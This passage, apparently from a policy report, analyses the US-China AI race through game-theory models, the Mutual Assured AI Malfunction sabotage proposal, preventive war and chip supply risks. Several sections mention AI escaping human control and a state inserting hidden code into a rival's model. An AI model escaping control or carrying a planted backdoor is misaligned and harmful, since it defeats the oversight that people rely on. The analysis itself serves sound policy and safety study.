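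If China cooperates, the United States now prefers to cooperate too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. This change happens once the shared harm exceeds 1, the amount a country used to gain by cheating. If China sabotages, the United States still prefers to sabotage. But if a second rushed project added another 2 of harm, both countries would get −3 from mutual sabotage, and each would do better to cooperate even if the other sabotaged.

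### What makes it a game of trust?

Game theorists call the game in the second table a trust dilemma, a coordination game or a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, known as Nash equilibria, in which neither country can gain by changing only its own move. These are mutual cooperation and mutual sabotage, and both countries prefer mutual cooperation.

If a country were certain that its rival was holding back, it would hold back too in a game of trust but take advantage in a prisoner's dilemma. Good evidence about what the rival is doing can therefore solve a game of trust, but solving a one-off prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, for instance by punishing cheats.

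Abraham and colleagues derive the threshold at which one game becomes the other. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. One of them is certain to develop AGI first, and it gets a payoff of *A* while the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, each faces an expected harm of *c* from dangers such as losing control of the AI. When both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. When only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability *x*, which is less than a half.

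If its rival keeps to the normal pace, a country that does the same can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. By accelerating it can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. It therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c* by accelerating, which gives the condition:

- If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate.
- If it is less than *c*, they are in a game of trust, and both keeping to the normal pace is also stable.

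For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the country that builds it first and 20 to the other, and the slower country has a 30% chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 50% to 70%, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 80 = 16. The countries can therefore sustain restraint only if the shared danger reduces each one's expected payoff by more than 16.

In this model, a country never holds back when its rival accelerates, because it incurs *c* either way and accelerating improves its chance of coming first. This result follows from the assumption that two rushed projects are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues note that if each additional project raised the risk, the countries might choose differently.

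The study also has a version with many rounds, in which both countries benefit from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, *g* a country's gain in that round if both keep to the normal pace, and *h* its gain if it alone accelerates. For countries that stick to one pace until AGI arrives, restraint is stable if:

((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *g* − *h*

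With the numbers from the example and a shared cost of 10, the term in square brackets is 6. If a round lasts a year and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in it, restraint is stable as long as a year of normal progress is worth at least 0.67 more than a year of accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 6. An agreement that holds comfortably while AGI seems distant could therefore collapse as AGI gets close.

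Much of the yearly gain would come from AI systems already deployed in the economy. A country that earns a lot from deployment, and would have to divert chips from it to accelerate, has a larger *g* − *h* and more reason to be patient.

### Does racing defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a game of trust. For the sake of argument, they accept the usual assumptions behind the case for racing, which are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They then try to show that racing is a mistake if these assumptions are true.

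Their first reason is the danger that a rival would attack an American project. The United States could avoid this only if one of three things were true:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no need to.
- It might keep the project secret, which would be hard when a project needs huge data centres.
- Its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety.

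Spying doesn't solve this problem, because a rival that can steal the leader's research catches up, and one that can't has more reason to attack.

The second reason is loss of control. An AI that could defeat every army on Earth would be just as dangerous to its own country if it escaped control. To gain such an advantage before anyone else caught up, it would have to improve extremely quickly, which would leave its developers little time to find new ways to control it. The third reason is the threat to democracy at home, where whoever controlled the AI would also have a decisive advantage.

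*The Manhattan Trap* summarises the choice with a payoff table. In the two cells where the states choose differently, it prints the payoffs in an order that doesn't fit its own description of the game, so the version here swaps them. Every cell here lists the payoff of the state on the left first, as does the stag hunt table in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda.

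| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *t* be the probability a state assigns to its rival holding back. The state's expected payoff is 10*t* if it holds back and 2*t* + (1 − *t*) if it races, so holding back is better if *t* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that methods of checking an agreement could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

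That conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs chosen. Someone who fears that a defeated country would lose its independence for good might change the 0 to −20. The game would still be one of trust, but a state would need to be at least 72% sure that its rival would cooperate. If a mutual race were also nearly as bad as defeat, at −15 instead of 1, the figure would fall to 38%. People who agree that the race is a game of trust can therefore disagree about whether a particular treaty is safe to sign.

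*The Manhattan Trap* illustrates low trust with a hypothetical in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it and ending humanity. The United States also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't, and considers that outcome just as bad. A state that cares only about its own survival goes ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back only if evidence lowered its estimate of the chance that China will build superintelligence to below 10%.

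An advocate of racing could also dispute the table's payoff of 2 for racing while the rival holds back. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence might rate winning alone at 15, above the 10 for mutual restraint. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma, and that government would race even if it trusted its rival to hold back. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Such arguments persuade only governments that already take the dangers seriously, and one sceptical government is enough to start a race.

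### When would self-interest favour a pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, use a model that says how seriously a government would have to take the danger. Each of two states either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Pausing slows a state down. The decision depends on four quantities:

- *C* is the harm from losing control of superintelligence, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
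- *W* is the winner's advantage. It runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- Δ is the gap in capability between the two states.
- σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The larger it is, the more luck matters.

Let *s* be the safety level of a racing state, 0.85 here, and let *q* be the chance that the rival would win if both states made the same choice. Racing gives a state a boost of *b* = (1 − *s*)/σ. The conditions for pausing, where exp is the exponential function, are:

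- If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when *C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − exp(−*b*)) × *q* − 1.
- If its rival races, a state should pause anyway when *C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (exp(*b*) − 1) × *q* − 1.

For two equal states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The table gives one state's expected payoffs for a value of *C* in each range.

| Harm from losing control, *C* | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Result |
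|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race, as in a prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | A game of trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause, whatever the other does |

A government that considers human extinction ten times as bad as victory is good would therefore pause even if its rival did not, provided it also accepted the 15% risk estimate. Roussel and colleagues base that estimate on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. A leader who thought the risk was 1% would need a much higher *C* to make the same choice.

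The thresholds depend heavily on the other quantities. If σ doubles to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners brings a less reliable advantage. States are therefore most tempted to race when they are confident about how to build superintelligence, which fits the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowledge can be dangerous. Reducing *W* to 0.7 also lowers the first threshold to about 0.8, so anything that leaves the loser better off, such as a promise to share the benefits, makes a pause easier to sustain.

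A gap between the states makes the weaker one less willing to pause. With a lead of 0.2, and *W* and σ back at 1 and 0.1, the leader will pause if its rival does, however small the danger, and will pause alone if *C* is at least 1.4. The trailing state will pause alongside the leader only if *C* is at least 3.6. When *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and its rival races to overtake it, which the paper calls "Subversion". A comfortable lead therefore makes it easier for the United States to pause but does not guarantee that China will do the same.

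When both states pause in this model, each still has an even chance of building superintelligence, only slowly and safely. A lasting ban would remove that chance. Suppose that such a ban left each state with a payoff of 0.5, and that a state that broke it was sure to win. Breaking the ban would then be worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so states would respect it only if *C* were at least 2.3, compared with 1.6 in the original model.

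Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite public statements by leading researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration (in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI) and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This is good evidence that concern has grown, but not that any government now fears losing control more than it wants to win. Most of the evidence is also Western, while the model requires both states to pause. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until developers can show it is safe.

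### Firms, gradual progress and wide deployment

The models by Root, Abraham and Roussel have two players, each of which can set the pace for its whole country. The US government doesn't have that much control over its AI companies, which race each other as well as China. Roussel and colleagues describe these races as nested games. A president who might lose the next election may also prefer a quick success to a policy that takes ten years to work. *Racing to the Precipice* allows for many teams, but it gives every team the same enmity towards every other, so it can't represent two American firms that are commercial rivals and still want the same country to win. If Washington and Beijing agreed to slow down, each would still have to get its own companies to do so.

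The models also treat the arrival of AGI or superintelligence as a single event that settles who has won. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might carry on and build its own. If it can catch up within months, as Chinese laboratories have so far, *W* is small. At *W* = 0.3 and σ = 0.1, two equal states would pause together however small they thought the danger was.

Gradual progress would also remove part of the case for restraint. Katzke and Futerman rely on a decisive advantage to explain why a rival would attack and why developers would lose control, but they accept that gradual progress would probably not produce one. They therefore aim their argument at people who expect a sudden leap. It gives no reason to stop ordinary competition in chips, models and drones, and they say a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

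These models leave out wide deployment of AI, which is their most important omission for a government deciding how to use its chips. In most of them, a state can either race or hold back, and holding back means developing AI more slowly. Abraham and colleagues come closest to including deployment, because *B* is what a country gains by adopting AGI that its rival developed. But they combine the benefits of developing and adopting AI in one payoff, and they suggest that future work treat development and adoption as separate strategies.

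A small change to their one-round model shows why this matters. Let *d* be the value of the deployment that a country gives up when it accelerates, because the chips are no longer available to hospitals, factories or the army. If its rival is accelerating, a country now gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *d* by accelerating too. If the rival keeps to the normal pace, the country gains that amount minus *c* by accelerating.

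In this example, *d* is 8, *c* is 5 and *x* is still 0.3. Reaching AGI first is still worth an extra 80 to the United States. It gains 8 by accelerating if China does and 3 if China doesn't, so it accelerates either way. China may be better at applying other people's inventions, so here reaching AGI first is worth only an extra 30 to it. China would lose 2 by accelerating if the United States accelerates and 7 if it doesn't, so it keeps its chips in deployment and copies what it can. Without *d*, China would have accelerated in both cases.

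These numbers are invented, but the result looks much like the two countries' policies in 2026. It also suggests that a country can let its rival race even if it distrusts the rival and sees the danger. The result would change if Chinese leaders decided that coming second would mean losing their independence, because *A* − *B* would then be far larger than anything they could gain from deployment.

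## What happens to AI development if the rivalry turns violent?

A state that cannot win the AI race but finds losing unacceptable may try to stop the leader. It could corrupt a training run, cut off the leader's chips or bomb its data centres. Root's games of sabotage help explain why a government might be tempted to do this, but they don't show whether the sabotage would work or how the victim would respond.

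### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower would have ensured its own ruin by launching a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

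In this argument, the state that is behind in the race has a reason to act before it knows whether the leader will keep control of superintelligence. If the leader keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the AI itself may threaten everyone. Promises from the leader would not reassure the state that is behind. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, points out that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

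The proposal includes a ladder of increasingly severe actions. It starts with spying, because a state has to know what its rival is doing. *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists the later steps as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. IAPS gives a more specific list of what China might do to the United States. China could begin with cyberattacks on training runs, then secretly hire American criminals to cut cables or damage a data centre's grid connection. It could then escalate to assassinating leading researchers and firing missiles at data centres, and finally to using nuclear weapons, including high-altitude explosions that would destroy electronics across much of the country.

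A nuclear power deters by threatening to retaliate after an attack, while a state practising MAIM acts before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM can hold off a dangerous bid for superintelligence for some years, until states have a more stable arrangement.

For MAIM to be stable, they want states to do four things:

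- Agree on the ladder in advance, so that a small act of sabotage does not look like the start of a war.
- Explain which AI projects they would treat as threats, and keep discussing this as AI changes.
- Let rivals check what their largest data centres are doing.
- Avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

The last condition matters because MAIM works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable. Governments usually try to protect their most valuable industries, but a state that made its data centres impossible to attack could appear to be preparing a bid for dominance.

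### Where is the red line?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step China should act if the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence. Each step may look too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja draw the red line at recursive self-improvement. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation without human help. They expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond.

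MIRI's Abecassis is less confident that a rival would notice recursive self-improvement and react in time. The process could move too fast, and waiting until it begins leaves almost no margin for error. It is also hard to distinguish from ordinary progress, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too. Even developers, who know more about their models than a foreign government would, struggle to predict how good the next one will be, and they often find ways to improve it after training.

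Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line does not have to be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, but rivals still seem reluctant to test the threshold.

This shows that a vague threat can deter, but the comparison with AI is imperfect. A government that shuts down another country's power grid knows it is being hostile, while a company that hands a little more of its research to AI is doing ordinary business. A vague threat is unlikely to restrain the company unless its government understands the threat and passes it on.

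Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Foreign governments could monitor these far more easily than a model's abilities. But such an early line would delay many of the benefits of advanced AI along with the dangers.

### How much can a rival see?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that even a clear red line is of little use if nobody can tell when a state has crossed it. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might train its models underground or spread the work across many sites. Even if a rival could see the buildings, it might be unable to judge how dangerous the AI inside was, and the models that matter most would probably be unreleased.

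Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence more dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think states can already see a good deal, because security at most laboratories is lax. Better monitoring methods are possible, such as chips that report their location and AI that helps inspectors check data centres. Governments won't hurry to adopt these without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage would provide.

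Abecassis finds part of this circular, because a state that threatens sabotage unless its rival accepts inspections would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten targets that are easier to find, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but that would be closer to blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

During the Second World War, the Allies acted on poor information and took serious risks to sabotage a German nuclear programme that was nowhere near producing a bomb. Germany had decided in 1942 not to build the factories a bomb would need. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. Germany repaired the plant within months, American bombers attacked it in November, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining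 heavy water in early 1944.

### Would sabotage work?

Stopping that one plant took three operations, and a national AI industry has far more targets. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND wrote an early critique of MAIM, and Mazarr restates its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to prevent the attack.

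Cyberattacks have limits too. Stuxnet, a computer worm discussed in MIRI's essay, damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium programme but probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. AI developers watch their training runs closely and save copies as they go, so they can return to the last good copy. A worm that destroyed chips would have to spread across different kinds of hardware, run by different organisations, before anyone turned off the power.

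Abecassis has also taken part in exercises in which players act as the American and Chinese governments. The players often sabotage each other's AI projects, and both projects continue more slowly. Suppose the leader needs 24 months to reach superintelligence and the follower 30, and sabotage cuts each project's rate of progress by a fifth. The leader now needs 30 months and the follower 37.5, so the gap grows from 6 months to 7.5. If only the follower's sabotage works, both finish in month 30.

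The RAND critics also argue that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it. The threat of sabotage may therefore give the state little reason to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. If rivals target the most dangerous methods, a state may choose safer ones. If it protects itself instead, it will have less money for research. A state that ignores repeated warnings gives its rivals good evidence of its intentions. They also think AI projects are easier to damage than critics suggest, because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

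IAPS suggests that China could undermine an American model without destroying anything, by inserting hidden code into it or merely claiming to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to trust the model with sensitive military work, which is where a decisive advantage would have to come from.

The evidence suggests that sabotage would delay AI development rather than end it. Whether a delay would let the trailing country catch up depends on the size of the lead. In July 2026 the best measured Chinese model was about six months behind the American frontier, so a six-month delay affecting only American laboratories would have let China catch up. But to stay level, China would have had to repeat the sabotage and avoid similar losses at home.

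### Would sabotage lead to war?

The United States might respond to sabotage with force. Wildeford and Delaney note that its 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders expected them to, the threat of sabotage would deter the United States much less.

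MIRI's essay argues that if sabotage can only delay a project, a state may have to deter its rival with broader threats, such as attacks on power stations or military bases. Threats to punish a country are usually more likely to escalate than threats to make one project fail. The RAND critique, as Mazarr quotes it, warns of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia and could easily misread what it sees.

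Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance is already threatening its rivals, so sabotage is self-defence. Without an agreed escalation ladder, a frightened state might skip the smaller steps and go to war. They think Russia, whose own AI programme is weak, might do this if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing other countries' AI. They expect norms to change as governments learn more about superintelligence, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

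The ladder would be safer than an immediate strike, but two of their claims are hard to reconcile. They say that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it can't tell who is responsible, and that early, mild attacks can warn a state that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack can slow a project, but the victim may blame an accident, a criminal gang or the wrong country. The attack works as a warning only if the victim knows who carried it out, and the victim then also knows whom to retaliate against.

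IAPS has put numbers on the whole argument. Its review of the debate, by Delaney, estimates three probabilities:

- There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months.
- If both happen, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

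Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and the steps affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. But Delaney had co-written the article saying mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work, and a 25% chance is high enough for a government to plan for.

### When would a state attack first?

The most extreme form of escalation is preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which competition over AGI could lead to such a war. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

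This is surprising because MAIM is mainly about a lagging state attacking the leader. One possible explanation is that a state with AGI already knows what its AGI can do and may have better weapons, while a lagging state would have to start a war based on a forecast.

A RAND report quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) identifies four factors that would affect a government's decision about whether to attack: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the government would lose by attacking, and whether it thinks conflict is coming anyway.

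A government can become much more willing to attack its rival if it starts to believe that war may come anyway, even if its forecasts about AI haven't changed. Suppose that a government sees a 50% chance that its rival will come to dominate it, and rates that harm at 100 units. An attack would halve the chance, which reduces the expected harm by 25 units. But the attack would also bring a 30% chance of a major war, which the government also rates at 100 units. That adds 30 units of expected harm, so the government waits. Now suppose that the government already expects a 20% chance of such a war even if it does nothing, and an attack would raise this to 30%. The attack still reduces the expected harm from domination by 25 units, but it now adds only 10 units from war, so the government has reason to attack.

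The danger also depends on what leaders believe about AI. According to the RAND report, it is greatest when they expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as Ding expects, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack. In RAND exercises based on its "Two Moonshots" scenario, Predd and colleagues found that participants who expected a first-mover advantage urged more aggressive responses.

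Clark points out a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders who understand how powerful AI could become can prepare for it, but they may also be more willing to attack a rival.

Some American analysts now discuss such attacks openly. In an August 2026 report for CNAS, Stokes urged the government to consider whether diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks or military strikes could stop China from reaching AGI first. Although the United States was ahead, he wanted it to prepare for a surprise Chinese breakthrough. At a public event on 3 September, he said that agencies such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. His call attracted press coverage, including *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026).

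Stokes himself warned that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to a French news report, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, went further, calling it "the height of recklessness" to strike Chinese data centres over how China might use them.

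A government can plan an attack without ever carrying it out, and the planning may reveal that the attack would fail. But public American discussion of strikes creates another form of Jervis's security dilemma, because it gives China a reason to protect its data centres and to draw up similar plans against American ones.

### Building AI under threat

A state that fears an attack on its AI industry can harden or disperse its data centres, keep its progress secret, or run a slower, more open programme that alarms its rivals less. These choices affect a concentrated push to develop AI differently from wide deployment.

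Hardening data centres against attack is expensive. If thick walls, air defences and spare power supplies add a quarter to the cost of each one, the same budget buys a fifth less computing. This reduces the computing available under both strategies, but any delay does more harm to a push, because a rival may use the time to catch up.

The need to disperse hardware in wartime also favours wide deployment over large training runs. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so it is easiest to keep them together, but copies of a finished model can work separately in different cities. If sites are the same size, an enemy that destroys two of four training sites removes half the training hardware, while one that destroys two of forty deployment sites removes only 5% of the deployment hardware. Methods for training across distant sites could narrow this difference.

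The RAND report that Clark quotes recommends dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable places. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy is similar and draws on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Mazarr also proposes concealing parts of the AI industry and actively defending them.

This advice conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay vulnerable enough that no state dares to bid for dominance. Mazarr argues that this is the reverse of what kept the peace during the Cold War. Neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither had much to gain by attacking first. MAIM instead makes the first strike a permanent part of the system.

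Which side is right depends largely on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than others, so no state would suddenly be able to dominate the rest. In that case, protecting data centres well would make an attack less tempting without alarming anyone much. If a sudden leap is possible, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, a rival may see a new underground data centre as preparation for one, and so have a reason to attack before it is finished.

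Secrecy creates a similar problem. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its AI industry, makes its progress hard to judge and promises massive retaliation against any attack. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. The strategy would probably push the United States towards a concentrated programme, because a laboratory cannot easily hide a model that it sells to millions of people. Secrecy could also lead a rival to assume the worst about a project that was going badly.

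A slower and more open programme would give rivals less reason to attack. According to IAPS, a government that prefers MAIM to a race could build data centres in remote places, away from military bases and essential services, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. It could also stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see more of what it was doing. But spies who can see into a laboratory may also be able to steal its models. Theft would badly damage a state that relies on a technological lead and do less harm to one that relies on wide deployment.

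Mazarr proposes a different kind of openness, in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he would combine the promises with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and much stronger protection for society as a whole.

### Data centres in wartime

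States have already attacked data centres during wars. In March 2026, while fighting the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had aimed an early cruise missile attack at a Ukrainian government data centre. Shortly before the invasion, Ukraine had changed its law to let officials move government data to cloud services, which can store it in other countries.

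These cases are good evidence that an enemy will target data centres, including those owned by private companies. They are much weaker evidence of how long a frontier laboratory would take to recover. A laboratory can copy a finished model abroad as easily as Ukraine copied its records, and run it wherever chips survive. It can also copy a half-trained model, but it needs another large cluster of chips to finish the training.

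Attacks on the American mainland would be a far greater escalation than attacks in the Gulf, but IAPS notes that they would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. Such a war would also threaten the supply of new chips.

### Losing Taiwan's chips

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association put its share of capacity for the most advanced processors, those with circuits smaller than 10 nanometres, at 92% in 2019 and 69% in 2022. Almost all the rest was in South Korea. Taiwan's share of AI processors is higher, because Nvidia relies almost entirely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make its best ones. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which reduces the dependence on Taiwan but does not end it.

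The economic costs of a blockade would extend far beyond AI. In 2022 the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions and other knock-on effects. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade would reduce world output by about 5% in its first year, and a war by about 10%, or $10 trillion. In the blockade scenario, China would lose almost 9% of its output and the United States a little over 3%. These figures come from economic models that nobody has tested against a real blockade.

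The effect on AI development is harder to estimate, and what follows is inference. Existing chips would keep working, so a state could run about as many copies of its models as before, but its compute would grow more slowly or not at all. By Epoch AI's count, total AI compute recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a state had expected to grow at that rate and its growth stopped completely, it would have 38% of the compute it had expected after one year, and 15% after two.

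A war that cut off the supply of new chips would probably hurt a concentrated push for more capable models more than wide deployment of existing ones. Suppose the next model needs a training run that would take three months on ten times today's hardware. At the recent rate of growth, that hardware would be available in about two and a half years. Without new chips, the same run would take 30 months on today's stock. Better methods could shorten it, but researchers would have less compute for the experiments that produce them. Meanwhile, hospitals, factories and armies could still get better at using the models they had.

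A government could sustain an AI push for a while by taking chips from other users. Based on Epoch AI's and Segal's figures for 2025, if Washington gave all American AI compute to a single project of OpenAI's size, the project's compute would grow about sixfold, equal to nearly two years of normal growth. But the government could do this only once, and it would have to shut down most other uses of AI in the middle of a war. A frightened government might still do it, so a chip shortage could lead to a more concentrated programme even though it makes the push harder.

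Losing Taiwan's most advanced chip factories would affect drone production much less, because drones use cheap commercial electronics. But Taiwan also makes many ordinary chips, and American manufacturers would struggle to replace Chinese magnets and batteries. In a long war, the country with more of its own factories could keep deploying weapons after its enemy had run short of parts.

The war's length would also affect the balance of compute between the United States and China. In May 2025, the United States had about five times as much compute as China. If the American stock stopped growing while China kept making its own chips, China would catch up in a little over two years by doubling its stock every year, or in four years by increasing it by 50% a year. Both estimates may be too short, because Chinese factories use foreign equipment and materials, and a war would interrupt those supplies.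 A blockade of a few months would leave the American lead almost intact.

China would gain little compute by capturing TSMC's factories, at least at first, because the factories depend on foreign machines, materials and skilled engineers. It could do more damage to American AI by stopping them from supplying anyone. A blockade would amount to large-scale sabotage without an attack on American soil. The economic cost to China is a strong reason not to try it, but as China learns to make its own advanced chips, it would lose less AI hardware if TSMC's supply stopped. Export controls that speed up this process may therefore make Taiwan's factories a more tempting target.

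## Can rivals slow down without losing?

Sabotage and war are dangerous ways to hold back a rival. The United States and China could instead slow down together, or one of them could slow down alone and accept a smaller lead. The usual objection to both is that a state may lose if it holds back and its rival doesn't.

In the autumn of 2026, people began to test whether rivals can slow down without losing. An American company postponed a training run because of safety concerns, and the American and Chinese governments added AI to their trade talks.

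### The case for restraint

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung describe three dangers in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). A state that starts a race may be overtaken by its rival. The race may lead to war, and people may lose control of AI altogether, which no earlier arms race could have caused.

Rendall and colleagues think a race could cause a war even if nobody planned to bomb a data centre. Governments can count missiles but not AI capability, so each of two rivals may conclude that it is stronger. A state might enter a crisis without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces. A weaker state that was losing ground might also let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launches.

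A race makes it harder to keep control of AI because it leaves less time and money for safety research, encourages secrecy and discourages American and Chinese researchers from working together. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Nobody had built such systems, so the forecast is better evidence of researchers' concern than of the size of the risk.

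Rendall and colleagues also worry about the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides what happens to everyone. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead.

Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build a long lead and then use part of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China stays peaceful while it falls behind and the American government wants to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration does. They also think China is not yet racing, partly because neither country has imposed secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race. American chip controls weaken that contrast.

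### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in her and her colleagues' collection, which also contains Fearon's chapter on deterrence. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments know something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. From 1945 to 1962, similar uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI arrives sooner, governments have less time to make such mistakes.

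Kreps also expects AGI to help prevent wars once it exists. It could forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade, or what sanctions would do to both economies. If governments on both sides used similar forecasts, they would misread each other less often. Kreps thinks the governments could build separate systems and agree on how to test them, but does not expect them to share one system under the United Nations.

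Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to track each other's progress, through published test results or how much compute each uses. A race makes this less likely. Kreps acknowledges that an open state may lose out to a more secretive one, and that China might prefer secrecy. Openness would also reduce uncertainty if AI developed slowly, so most of the benefit seems to come from openness and little from speed.

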